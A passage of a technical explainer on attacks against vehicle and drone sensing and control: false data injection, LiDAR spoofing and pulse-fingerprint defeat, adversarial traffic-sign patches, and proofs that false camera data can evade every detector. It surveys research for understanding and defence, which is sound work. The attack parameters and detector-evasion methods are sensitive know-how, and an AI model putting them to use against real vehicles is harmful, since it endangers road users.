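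The lane-keeping car is a borderline plant because neither its offset nor its heading corrects itself, and a heading error also adds to the offset at every frame. Suppose the car is moving at 30 metres per second and a small false residual makes the error in its estimated heading grow by a hundredth of a degree per frame. If the false data conceal the resulting motion, the hidden offset is about 32 centimetres after 50 frames and 1.3 metres after 100, so doubling the duration of the attack roughly quadruples the offset.

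### Estimating the state when some sensors lie

The estimators described so far treat every reading as genuine. *Secure state estimation* allows for false readings by searching for the state that fits the readings of as many sensors as possible. With enough spare sensors, it can recover the true state to within an error proportional to the noise.

In the power-line example, one spare meter is enough to detect a false reading but not to identify which meter gave it. Suppose the meters read 5, 4 and 7, and exactly one is false. It could be the first (the true readings are 3, 4 and 7), the second (5, 2 and 7) or the third (5, 4 and 9).

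A system can withstand s compromised sensors only if the remaining sensors still determine the state after *any* 2s are removed. Control theorists call this property 2s-sparse observability. The number is 2s rather than s because of the ambiguity in the example. Suppose two states each explain the data after s sensors are discarded as false. Together, the two explanations discard at most 2s sensors, and all the others agree with both states. If those others are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. If they are not, an attacker may be able to make a false state look as plausible as the true one.

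In the most favourable case, each sensor's readings are enough to determine the whole state. This can include quantities the sensor doesn't measure directly, because the estimator uses a window of several readings. For instance, a series of offsets also shows how fast the car is drifting. The estimator then works like a majority vote, tolerating one compromised sensor out of three but not two out of four. Khazraei and Pajic point out that even then, these methods require that fewer than half of the sensors are compromised.

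Khazraei and Pajic consider it hard to justify assuming a limit on the number of compromised sensors when all the sensors send their data over one network, since an attacker on the network may be able to alter every message. They find that without this limit, secure estimation can fail even when the plant is stable, whereas Mo and Sinopoli found that only unstable plants were at risk with a Kalman filter. The estimator that Khazraei and Pajic study computes each window's state without using its previous estimate, so it may lack some of the protection that a Kalman filter gets from using past estimates.

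Searching for the false sensors can also be slow. With 20 sensors, of which up to nine may be compromised, there are about 432,000 possible sets of false sensors. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity in control problems*, say such problems are usually intractable to solve exactly, so engineers use approximations. Two common approximations are to replace the count of false sensors with a quantity that is easier to minimise, and to choose the sensors one at a time. Khazraei and Pajic note that the first approximation recovers the true state only under stricter conditions.

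Their remedy is to authenticate messages intermittently. Authenticating every message would prevent these attacks over the network, but would constantly use extra computation and bandwidth. They prove that, with a suitable detector, authenticating some of the sensors once in every fixed interval keeps the error bounded. The scalar example suggests why. In the plant with A = 1.1, the hidden error is only 1.8 after ten steps. If the tenth reading is genuine, it brings the average of g to about 4 and pulls the estimate back towards the true value. The attacker knows that such a reading is coming, so cannot let the error grow to 128.

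### A secret signal in the commands

In a replay attack, the recorded readings were once genuine, so they look normal to the detector. *Watermarking* counters this by having the controller add a small, secret random signal to each command. The detector includes the signal in its prediction, so the signal does not increase the residual in normal operation. A recording contains the plant's response to an old signal, so it no longer matches the prediction. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) classes watermarking as active detection, in contrast to methods that only observe the loop.

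Suppose the residual normally has a variance of 1, and the secret signal moves the next reading by a random amount with a variance of 0.5. During a replay, the recording and the prediction contain unrelated movements, and their difference adds 1 to the residual's variance. Ignoring longer-lasting effects, the average of g doubles from 1 to 2, and the detector soon raises an alarm. If the signal's variance is a tenth as large, the average rises only to 1.1, and detection takes much longer.

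The secret signal disturbs the plant all the time, whether or not anyone is attacking. In the car, it would make the steering tremble slightly and continually. Watermarking also works only if the attacker cannot reproduce the plant's response to the signal. An attacker who can read the commands and has a good model of the plant can calculate that response, which is why a covert attack with full knowledge still succeeds. If the attacker adds a slowly growing error to live readings instead of replacing them, the response remains in the data, so a test that checks only for that response will miss the attack.

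### Checking the command as well as the measurement

The residual in all these methods compares a measurement with a prediction. Li and colleagues argue that a second comparison detects attacks more reliably. Their *input residual* compares the command u with the one that the control law prescribes for the estimated state:

r_u = u − Fx̂

Here F is the controller's gain matrix, and in normal operation r_u equals a reference signal that the operator knows. Li and colleagues report that a detector that uses the ordinary residual is less capable than one that uses the input residual. Their explanation is that attacks and ordinary uncertainties, such as faults, affect different parts of the combined record of commands and measurements, and that a detector that examines only the measurements mixes the effects of attacks with those of uncertainties.

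Under the definition, whether an attack can be detected depends on where the check is made. At the controller, the command always fits the received data because the controller computed it from those data. A monitor at the plant's end of the network has the genuine measurements. If false data have hidden an error of 5, the monitor would find the plant 5 units off target while receiving commands meant for a plant on target. This mismatch could expose an attack that doesn't show up in the ordinary residual, but the monitor needs the control law and must be protected from the attacker.

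Some attacks defeat this check too. Li and colleagues describe a general class of undetectable attacks that they call *image attacks*, using "image" in the linear algebra sense rather than to mean a camera image. The image of the plant is the set of all combinations of commands and measurements that the plant can produce, so false data drawn from that set are consistent with a healthy plant.

Most of this theory assumes the attacker has a model of the plant. In 2026, ud din and colleagues reported that an attacker with only recordings of normal operation evaded five intrusion detection systems and caused a 2.51-metre lane departure in simulation. The attacker still had to read and overwrite sensor messages on a vehicle network that did not authenticate them.

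## How do sensor attacks work when a learned model interprets the data?

An attacker who cannot reach a car's internal network can still influence what the sensors receive. In *signal spoofing*, the attacker sends light, sound or radio waves into a sensor to make its measurement false. In *scene manipulation*, the attacker changes the surroundings, for instance by sticking a printed pattern on a stop sign. The camera takes an accurate picture of the altered sign, but the trained model misreads it.

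Signal spoofing replaces the camera's image z with one that the scene did not produce. In scene manipulation, the camera records the scene correctly, and the attack exploits the network's error in interpreting the image. A sensor that authenticates its signals can therefore reject false pulses, but it will measure an altered stop sign as accurately as an unaltered one. Ma and colleagues likewise say that changes to the scene bypass digital defences entirely.

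A learned model also affects how much a false input can change the output. In the linear loop, a false reading moves the estimate in proportion to its size. But an object detector produces a list of objects, and a small change in its input can add a car to that list or remove one.

### How false signals enter each sensor

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak at ground level, and many civilian ones carry no proof of origin, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with counterfeits. Shifting one signal by 100 nanoseconds changes the apparent distance to its satellite by 30 metres. Conventional software usually calculates the position and passes the error on to the learned parts of the system. A model that uses a car's position on a map to decide which traffic light applies to the car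 may then pick the wrong light.

Many motion sensors contain a tiny vibrating mass. Sound at the right pitch shakes this mass, and the sensor reports a rotation that is not happening. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that drones depend heavily on motion sensors to stay stable, and that one widely used autopilot runs its fastest control loop 400 times a second. A learned policy that takes the turn rate as input would counteract the false rotation, just as a conventional controller would. Satellite receivers and motion sensors each produce only a few numbers, so the residual tests in the last section apply to them fairly directly.

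A typical car radar sends out a signal in repeated sweeps of steadily rising frequency. When an echo returns, the outgoing frequency is higher than the echo's, and the difference gives the object's distance. The change in the echo from one sweep to the next gives the object's speed. An attacker who transmits a copy of the signal with a chosen delay can fake the echo of an object that is not there. Altering the copies between sweeps can also give that object a false speed. A model that classifies radar echoes may then report a ghost vehicle. If the attacker transmits noise instead, real objects become harder to detect and the model may miss them.

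Cameras are vulnerable to several kinds of signal:

- A bright light shone into the lens saturates the pixels, so the model may find no lane lines or signs. Many cameras also read an image row by row, and a light that flickers quickly enough adds stripes that can change how the model classifies an object.
- Electromagnetic interference induces voltages in the camera's circuits. It can corrupt pixels or whole rows even though the light reaching the lens is unchanged.
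- Sound can act through image stabilisation, which uses a gyroscope to detect shaking and moves the lens to compensate. If sound makes the gyroscope report false motion, the lens moves when it should stay still and blurs the image. The model may then miss a car, mistake it for something else or report an object in the blur.

An attacker can use a projector for signal spoofing, by projecting light into the camera's lens, or for scene manipulation, by projecting a picture of a pedestrian onto the road. The second is scene manipulation because the camera correctly records what is on the road.

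Attackers can also disrupt a sensor with signals it isn't designed to measure. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) used electromagnetic waves, rather than laser light, to disrupt a LiDAR. The waves affected its receiving circuit, internal monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts, even though LiDARs undergo strict electromagnetic compatibility tests.

### From a false pulse to a false car

Most LiDARs fire a laser pulse and time its echo. If the echo takes time t to return, the distance is

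d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light. An echo that arrives 67 nanoseconds late puts the object 10 metres too far away. Each measurement gives one point, and the points together form a *point cloud*, in which a trained detector looks for cars and pedestrians. An attacker who knows when the LiDAR will fire, and in which direction, can time false pulses to place points at chosen distances. This is a *synchronised* attack.

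Early attackers could add only a few false points to a LiDAR scan. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that imitating a realistic car just ahead takes about 2,000 points spread over 15 degrees, whereas earlier spoofers managed at most 200 points over less than 8 degrees. Attackers compensated by exploiting the detector. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) examined the limits of blind spoofing against Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and then used optimisation to find patterns that Apollo's model would detect as an obstacle. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports that the learned detector made blind spoofing difficult and that the optimised attack had a claimed success rate of 75 per cent. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020)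 described an attack that used at most 200 points and required no knowledge of the model's internals.

These attacks are possible partly because a useful detector has to recognise distant or half-hidden cars, which return far fewer than 2,000 points. A detector that has learned to do so may also accept a few false points as a car.

Better equipment later made this trick unnecessary on some sensors. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues added more than 6,000 false points to the scans of the Velodyne VLP-16, an older LiDAR that most previous studies had used, and could draw recognisable cars and people. Individual points were off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans.

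### What newer LiDARs block

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues examined nine LiDARs, six of them from a newer generation. Many of the newer ones fire at slightly random times to avoid interference from other LiDARs. This *timing randomisation* also prevents an attacker from predicting the next pulse. One newer model uses *pulse fingerprinting*, which sends pulses in pairs and accepts an echo only if the gap between its two pulses is right. Of the seven LiDARs on which the team measured false points, only the VLP-16, an older model, let an attacker arrange them in a chosen shape. The other older sensor in that group fires two lasers at once, so false points came in pairs at the same distance.

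The newer sensors were less successful against an attack that erases objects. In *high-frequency removal*, the attacker fires pulses faster than the LiDAR fires its own. A false pulse arrives during almost every measurement, so a car's points scatter to random distances. The attacker does not need to know when the LiDAR will fire, so randomising the firing times does not prevent the attack.

| LiDAR | Protection | Can an attacker draw a chosen shape? | Points removed in the attacked area |
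|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | Yes | 78% |
| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | No | 80% |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | No | 2% |

In a physical test, the removal attack hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that software struggles to restore the missing data because the remaining points are close to random noise and contain almost no information about the original scene.

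Sato and colleagues applied the measured capabilities to scenes from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, to estimate the effect on other detectors. Five detectors trained on KITTI accepted a false car in 80 to 100 per cent of cases without timing randomisation, but their average rates fell to between 16 and 34 per cent with it. The training data mattered at least as much as the sensor. When the team trained one detector design, PointPillars, on five datasets, the average success rate with randomised timing ranged from 10 per cent for Apollo's data to 100 per cent for the public nuScenes dataset. The nuScenes version could report a car from as few as ten points. A manufacturer could therefore make this attack much easier or harder by changing only the training data.

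Erasing a car also takes many more points than creating one. The fingerprinted LiDAR let through about 100 false points. In the simulations, limiting the attacker to 100 well-placed points reduced the success of creation attacks by only 3 per cent on average, but the same level of protection reduced the success of removal attacks by 63 per cent. A hundred points can be enough for a detector to recognise a car, whereas removing a hundred points from a nearby car leaves most of it visible. A detector that needs few points to recognise a car is harder to attack by removal but easier to attack by creation.

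### Attacking a car at 60 kilometres an hour

After these tests, a real attacker still faced two obstacles. Fingerprinting blocked most removal attacks, and the equipment had to keep its beam on a small moving sensor. A beam aimed one degree off misses by about 1.7 metres at 100 metres. Before 2025, experiments had targeted approaching vehicles only at speeds up to about 5 kilometres an hour.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a paper presented in 2025, addressed both. Their system located the target by its own laser light, which a LiDAR cannot stop emitting. To defeat fingerprinting, they relied on the fact that the sensor must allow a small error in the gap between pulses. If the tolerance is T_tol and the attacker's pulses are T_att apart, the chance of a match is roughly

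min(1, T_tol / T_att)

Pulses match about 5 per cent of the time when spaced at twenty times the tolerance, and always when spaced closer than the tolerance. Firing that fast overheats the laser, so the team concentrated the pulses on when the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide. In stationary tests at close range, the share of points removed rose from at most about 20 per cent to 96 per cent on the Hesai XT32 and 100 per cent on another fingerprinted model, the AT128.

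The team then drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR along a private road towards a pedestrian, who stood two metres to the side of the lane. The attack equipment was at the roadside, up to 110 metres from the car. They made four runs at each of six speeds. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian under attack at 60 kilometres an hour, and how often it missed the pedestrian without an attack.

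| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The results for the Horizon, which has no fingerprinting, are strong down to 20 metres, the car's braking distance at this speed if reaction time is ignored. The results for the fingerprinted AT128 are convincing only at longer range, because between 20 and 30 metres its detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attribute the weaker short-range attack to scans in which their equipment failed to pick up the LiDAR's light, but the detector missed so often without an attack that the experiment cannot show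 whether the attack had any effect at that distance. The two LiDARs also used different detectors, so the columns do not directly compare the sensors.

The road tests took place on a straight, flat road, and the attackers knew the height of the LiDAR in advance. The results suggest that about 95 per cent of the pedestrian's points had to disappear before the trained detector reliably failed. In a separate low-speed test, a self-driving vehicle hit an inflatable car, but its detector used a fixed rule to group nearby points instead of a trained model. Erasing nearly all of an object's points defeats both kinds of detector, so this attack depends little on machine learning.

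LiDAR attacks can also corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position. Many self-driving systems locate themselves by finding where the current scan best fits a stored map, and false points can shift the best fit. In tests on real ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in three popular localisation algorithms. The attack works best where the surroundings have few distinctive features. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended it to cities and indoor spaces by making the false points move over time, and found that a comparison with the vehicle's motion sensors exposes the attack.

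### Adding a second fingerprint

A more complex pulse pattern would be harder to match by chance, but Sato and colleagues explain in their account of the road tests that more pulses require more laser power, which may harm people's eyes. Dividing the permitted power among more pulses instead shortens the sensor's range.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, avoid adding pulses by randomising the relative strength of the existing two. Their prototype chip accepts a pair of echoes only if

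|measured gap − sent gap| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − sent ratio| ≤ ε

where the ratio compares the strengths of the two pulses, and τ and ε are the tolerances. The check works at any distance because both pulses travel the same path and lose the same proportion of their strength. If the pulses leave with strengths in the ratio 5 to 3, a genuine echo should return in the ratio 5 to 3, however faint it is. A rapid stream of identical false pulses may match the gap but will usually have the wrong ratio.

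In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the attack ruined every measurement without this protection, but 73 per cent survived with it. The researchers scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, rather than having the chip perform it live. They tested only the original high-frequency attack, and acknowledge that an attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would require a different defence. The result supports the principle, but it doesn't show how the chip would perform on a road or against an attacker who adapts to it.

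Even without such protection, these attacks are hard to sustain. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malware hidden inside the LiDAR, notes that spoofing from outside requires precise aim, tight timing and continuous contact with the sensor. Zhang and colleagues add that creating a false object within five metres of a vehicle remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors.

### Why a small pattern can change a model's output

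Scene manipulation requires no aiming, because a sticker stays where the attacker put it. The difficulty is finding a pattern that the model will misread.

A simple model shows why such patterns exist. Suppose it scores an image by

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and reports a stop sign when the score is high enough. Each x is the brightness of a pixel, from 0 to 1, and each w is a weight learned in training. Let the sign cover 10,000 pixels, with every weight equal to either 0.01 or −0.01. If noise changes each pixel by 1 per cent of full brightness, up or down at random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction for each pixel so that every change lowers the score. The score then falls by 1, a hundred times as far, although a person would barely notice the difference.

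Many neural networks, though nonlinear, respond roughly linearly to small changes in their input. Training software calculates how a network's output depends on each weight, and the same method can calculate how the output depends on each pixel. A model may therefore cope well with ordinary noise but fail when an attacker uses this calculation to choose the noise.

A change of 1 per cent is too faint to survive printing and photography. An *adversarial patch* instead makes a large change to a small area. In the simple model, changing 100 pixels, a hundredth of the sign, by their full range can also move the score by 1. The patch is easy to see, but a passer-by may take it for a sticker or graffiti.

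The pattern also has to work as a car approaches. Its size in the image grows, the viewing angle changes, and sunlight or shadow alters its colours. A common method therefore searches for the pattern p that maximises an average:

average over t of L(f(t(x, p)))

Here x is the scene without the pattern, t is a random combination of distance, angle, light and blur, f is the model's output, and L measures how close that output is to what the attacker wants. A computer simulates many such views, adjusts the pattern slightly to improve the average, and repeats. A pattern that works from only one position scores badly. The search usually also limits the pattern to printable colours. Each extra requirement leaves fewer patterns to choose from, so a robust pattern is often larger, more noticeable or less effective in any single view.

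An attacker can use the same approach to shape a solid object that deceives a LiDAR detector. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an object that hid an entire car from LiDAR perception with 80 per cent success when researchers placed it on the car's roof. The LiDAR still measured the surfaces of the car and the object correctly. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, such objects are limited by where an attacker can place them, how much of the scene they affect and which models they deceive.

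### Do the attacks work on cars that people can buy?

Carmakers do not publish their models, so an attacker usually has to optimise the pattern on a public *surrogate* model and hope that it also works on the target. Such a *transfer attack* can succeed because models trained for the same task often respond to similar features. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack of this sort on a commercial system, with altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a car in real driving.

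Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such results hold more widely on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks that hide signs, building each attack once on each of two surrogate models. Two cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, with one car recognising both. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, each of which they ran three times.

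Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The success rate was 6.67 per cent, against an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer between models in the original papers. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car, and each failed when the team switched to the other surrogate. The original results were a poor guide to which attacks would work. An attack with a published transfer rate of 89.8 per cent never succeeded, while one with a rate of 18.9 per cent produced one of the two successes.

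Wang and colleagues suspected that part of the explanation was memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign correctly. If a car remembers a sign after one detection, hiding the sign requires the attack to succeed at *every* moment when the car might detect it. Creating a false sign requires success only once. With n independent moments and a success rate p at each, the chances are

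hiding: pⁿ  creating: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each moment were independent, an attack that hides a sign 90 per cent of the time would have a 35 per cent chance of hiding it at ten moments in a row, and an attack that creates a false sign 10 per cent of the time would have a 65 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten. Successive camera frames are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from about 50–90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker knew the model.

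But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the car that the attacks fooled did remember stop signs. Differences in the cars' models or image processing probably also matter. Ma and colleagues write that changes to the environment can remain effective across models, tasks and software updates. The sign tests suggest that a particular pattern often does not. Still, an attacker who finds a pattern that works on a popular car could use it on every car with the same software.

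Three test runs are few, because an attack that works half the time would fail all three about one time in eight. The cars also travelled at only 5 miles an hour, in bright sunshine. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with about 4.5 seconds at 25 miles an hour. A faster car has fewer chances to detect the sign, so hiding the sign may be easier on an ordinary road than in the test.

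## Can false camera data escape every possible detector?

False camera data can escape every possible detector under certain conditions. In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei and colleagues proved that an attacker who can replace a system's camera images and falsify its other sensor data can drive many kinds of plant far off course, while even the best possible detector does little better than guessing. The attack does not depend on the neural network making a mistake. However, it requires access to data inside the vehicle, so the proof covers few of the attacks possible with stickers, projectors or lasers.

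### Why a false image needs a false state

Linear theory treats a false reading as the genuine reading y plus an error a. To make a position sensor report 10 centimetres less, the attacker subtracts 10 centimetres. A camera image doesn't contain the position as a number, so the attacker has to change pixels instead. Suppose a lane line appears as bright pixels in column 500, and would appear in column 520 if the car were 10 centimetres further over. To fake that position, the attacker has to darken column 500 and brighten column 520. By the next frame the car has moved and the line is in column 503, so the same change would leave the real line visible and add a false one beside it. The right change depends on the whole scene and differs in every frame.

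Khazraei and colleagues therefore describe a false image by the state it depicts. With G again standing for the camera, which turns the state x into an image, the attacker delivers

z = G(x − s)

y = C_s(x − s) + v

where s is the offset that the attacker wants to hide, C_s selects the quantities that the ordinary sensors measure, and v is their usual noise. They call x − s the *fake state*. If the car is 30 centimetres left of the lane centre and s is also 30 centimetres to the left, the image shows a car in the centre and the other sensors agree with it.

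In this attack, the network correctly interprets an image of the wrong place, whereas an adversarial patch makes a network misinterpret an image. Training the network to resist small perturbations therefore does not help. The attacker does not need to know how the network works and can change the image as much as necessary.

### Stealth against every detector

A detector that ignores its data and raises an alarm on a random 5 per cent of checks has false-alarm and detection rates of 5 per cent. Khazraei and colleagues use such random guessing as their baseline. An attack is *strictly stealthy* if no detector has a detection rate above its own false-alarm rate. It is *ε-stealthy* if no detector's detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than ε at any time after the attack begins. If ε is 0.1, a detector with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has at most a 15 per cent chance of detecting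 the attack.

Nobody can test every detector, so the proof compares the data themselves. Let P be the probability distribution of the whole record of measurements in normal operation, and Q the distribution under attack. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between them is

KL(Q‖P) = the average of log(Q/P) over data produced under attack

The divergence between the distributions of attacked and normal data is zero if the two are identical, and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For one reading with normally distributed noise, an attack that shifts the average by m standard deviations gives a divergence of m²/2. The divergences of independent readings add up.

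An attack is ε-stealthy if

KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/(1 − ε²))

For ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01, so an attacker can shift a single reading by about 0.14 standard deviations. But the limit applies to the whole record, so an attack that keeps shifting independent readings by the same amount will eventually exceed it.

The condition follows from two known results. First, the best possible test compares how probable the data are under Q and under P, and its advantage over guessing equals the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. Second, that distance is at most √(1 − e^(−KL)). Setting this bound equal to ε and solving for KL gives the condition.

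The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations in one reading gives a divergence of 0.02, twice the limit for ε = 0.1, yet the best test of that reading beats guessing by only 8 percentage points. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, a 2025 paper that also uses the divergence for nonlinear systems, cautions that the divergence may measure stealth poorly over short records, for example when the aim is to detect an attack as fast as possible.

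This definition of stealth is stricter than the one in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, which limits only the average divergence per step, so the total can grow without bound. The older definition could therefore count the constant shift of 0.2 in the earlier one-sensor example as stealthy, even though a cumulative test eventually catches it.

Better detectors can still help against attacks that exceed the limit. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) argues that most detectors treat attacks as ordinary faults, and develops a method for noisy linear systems that accounts for the attacker's efforts to avoid detection.

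### How the hidden offset grows

The fake state has to move as a real car would. The attacker therefore updates the offset by the rule

s(k+1) = f(x̂(k)) − f(x̂(k) − s(k))

Here f gives the plant's next state without a command, and x̂ is the attacker's estimate of the true state from the genuine data. The first term predicts where the plant would go from its true state, and the second predicts where it would go from the fake state. The same steering command acts in both cases, so its effect cancels out.

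If the plant is linear, f(x) = Ax, and this reduces to the earlier rule for hidden offsets, s(k+1) = As(k). That rule doesn't depend on the estimate, so the attacker can calculate every offset in advance.

Khazraei and colleagues simulated a lane-keeping car moving at 25 metres per second, with 100 control steps a second. Their attack started with an offset of 1 millimetre to the left and a heading error of 0.001 radians, or about 0.06 degrees. The first false image therefore showed the car slightly too far right and pointing right. The controller steered left until the data showed a centred, straight car, which left the real car pointing slightly left and drifting. In the linear model, the hidden offset grows by 2.5 centimetres a second, reaching about a metre after 40 seconds. The false images hide the drift, and a constant correction of 0.001 radians to the heading sensor's reading hides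 the turn.

A short calculation shows how little evidence this attack leaves. In the linear model, the fake state follows the same equation as the state of an unattacked car, with the same noise. The only difference is the small jump when the attack begins. The simulation's process noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in both offset (in metres) and heading (in radians), so each part of the jump is a tenth of a standard deviation. The divergence is

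0.1²/2 + 0.1²/2 = 0.01

This is just within the limit for ε = 0.1 and does not grow afterwards, so no detector using these data can beat guessing by more than 10 percentage points, however long the attack lasts. If the attacker starts with a jump one-tenth the size, the limit falls to 1 point, but the car takes about 400 seconds to drift a metre.

### What the theorem requires

The main theorem extends this idea to nonlinear plants and to controllers that map images directly to commands. Its main requirements are that the uncontrolled plant can move arbitrarily far from its operating point, that the controlled plant returns there exponentially fast after a small disturbance, and that the attacker's estimate of the state is accurate enough, given how nonlinear the plant is. An attack then exists that moves the plant any chosen distance while remaining ε-stealthy for some ε. The guarantee holds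 with the probability that normal noise stays within set bounds until the plant has moved that far.

The theorem does not guarantee that ε is small, but an attacker who knows the state exactly can make it arbitrarily small by choosing a small enough initial offset. An attacker with no estimate of the state can use the simpler rule s(k+1) = f(s(k)), but on a nonlinear plant must then trade stealth against damage.

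A plant that diverges quickly without control is easier to attack because the offset reaches a dangerous size sooner. This leaves less time for noise to exceed its bounds.

The theorem's conditions are also easier to meet when the *controlled* plant converges quickly. Engineers value fast convergence because it helps a system recover from gusts and bumps, but under attack the controller stabilises the fake state while the real car continues to drift. If the false data start to look abnormal, the controller treats the discrepancy as a disturbance and removes it, so a faster-converging controller does more to make the attacker's data look normal. A loop that removes half of a discrepancy at each step reduces 1 centimetre to about a hundredth of a millimetre in ten steps, whereas one that removes a tenth at each step leaves 3.5 millimetres.

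This help matters most when the plant is nonlinear and the attacker's estimate is imperfect, because each step can then introduce a new discrepancy. Khazraei and colleagues say that the attack's design does not depend on the controller when both the plant and the controller are linear, which agrees with the calculation for the car.

A slower controller would not be a defence. The theorem gives conditions under which an attack exists, so a system that does not meet them may still be vulnerable. A companion theorem covers any controlled plant that converges exponentially, though possibly with a larger ε. Khazraei and colleagues suggest that a plant that is stable without control may be secure, but leave the proof to later work.

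### The pendulum and the car

Khazraei and colleagues tested the attack in two simulations. In the first, a controller trained by reinforcement learning balanced an upright pendulum using camera images and an angular velocity sensor. The attack started with an offset of 0.001 in both angle and angular velocity, and drove the pendulum into the unsafe region. The detector's residual looked normal when the attacker used no estimate or had an estimation error of at most 0.05, but rose as the error increased.

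In the second, another controller trained by reinforcement learning steered the car. A separate network estimated the car's lane position for two detectors, chi-squared and CUSUM, each set to a 5 per cent false alarm rate. The attacker made false images by shifting the real ones sideways. The car drifted left or right, depending on the sign of the initial offset. Over 1,000 runs, both detectors raised alarms about as often during the attack as before it.

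These simulations are better evidence that the attack works than that the theorem's conditions hold. For the pendulum, the paper says the main theorem applies if the estimation error is below 0.051. But the theorem requires a sum of terms to be less than 0.057, and by the paper's figures one term alone is at least 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.066. For the car, the paper compares a value of 0.0106 with a limit of 0.032, but the factors it gives for that value multiply to about 0.03, which leaves almost no margin.

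The general formula for ε is also very loose. With the paper's figures for the car, it gives a value above 0.9, which does not rule out a detector that beats guessing by 90 percentage points. The direct calculation gives a much stronger guarantee, but only for the linear model and perfect false images.

### How much must the attacker know?

The theorem makes the usual worst-case assumption that the attacker knows the plant's dynamics, but it does not require the attacker to know the size or distribution of the noise. For linear plants, *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* finds that knowing the matrices A and C is enough, without the controller and estimator gains that earlier attacks required.

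Sometimes the attacker needs no model. In *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2024) studied a drone that combines satellite positions with motion-sensor readings. The attacker subtracts a steadily growing distance from the satellite position, so the drone drifts at a constant speed. Constant drift involves no continuing acceleration or rotation, so the genuine motion readings do not contradict the false positions. In simulation, a false drift of 5 centimetres a second took the drone 10 metres off course. Across 5,000 runs, two detectors set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent raised alarms at nearly their normal rates.

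That drone had no camera in its control loop, and a view of a fixed landmark could have revealed the drift. The lane-keeping car also differs from the drone because it has to turn slightly to drift sideways, and its heading sensor can detect that turn.

### Can the attacker produce the images?

The theorem shows that suitable false images exist, but not how to make them. Khazraei and colleagues acknowledge that physical spoofing may not be able to replace the images, so the attacker probably has to alter the camera's firmware, its driver software or the data travelling to the controller. They cite reported vulnerabilities in Hyundai and Tesla systems that allowed custom firmware or messages. These vulnerabilities make such access more plausible, but installing firmware somewhere in a car doesn't necessarily let an attacker rewrite its driving camera's images in real time.

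The false images must also be convincing. When a camera moves sideways, an object 10 metres away shifts five times as far across the image as one 50 metres away. Shifting the whole image by the same amount, as in the car simulation, does not reproduce this effect. Real images also contain traffic, shadows and rain, which do not depend only on the car's state.

The paper's phrase "any detector" covers only detectors that receive the position calculated by the perception network and the readings of the ordinary sensors, but not the raw pixels. If every false image were exactly G(x − s), access to the pixels would not help within the model, because an unattacked car in the fake state would produce the same image. If the false images are imperfect, a detector that examines pixels might detect the wrong perspective or a missing strip at the edge.

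*CIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on visual agents with learned world models, describes a more limited approach called Illusory, which makes small changes to an image and penalises differences from the image a model predicts. This can make each frame plausible by one measure of similarity, but it does not limit the divergence of the whole record, so it offers no guarantee against other detectors.

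### What if the other sensors remain genuine?

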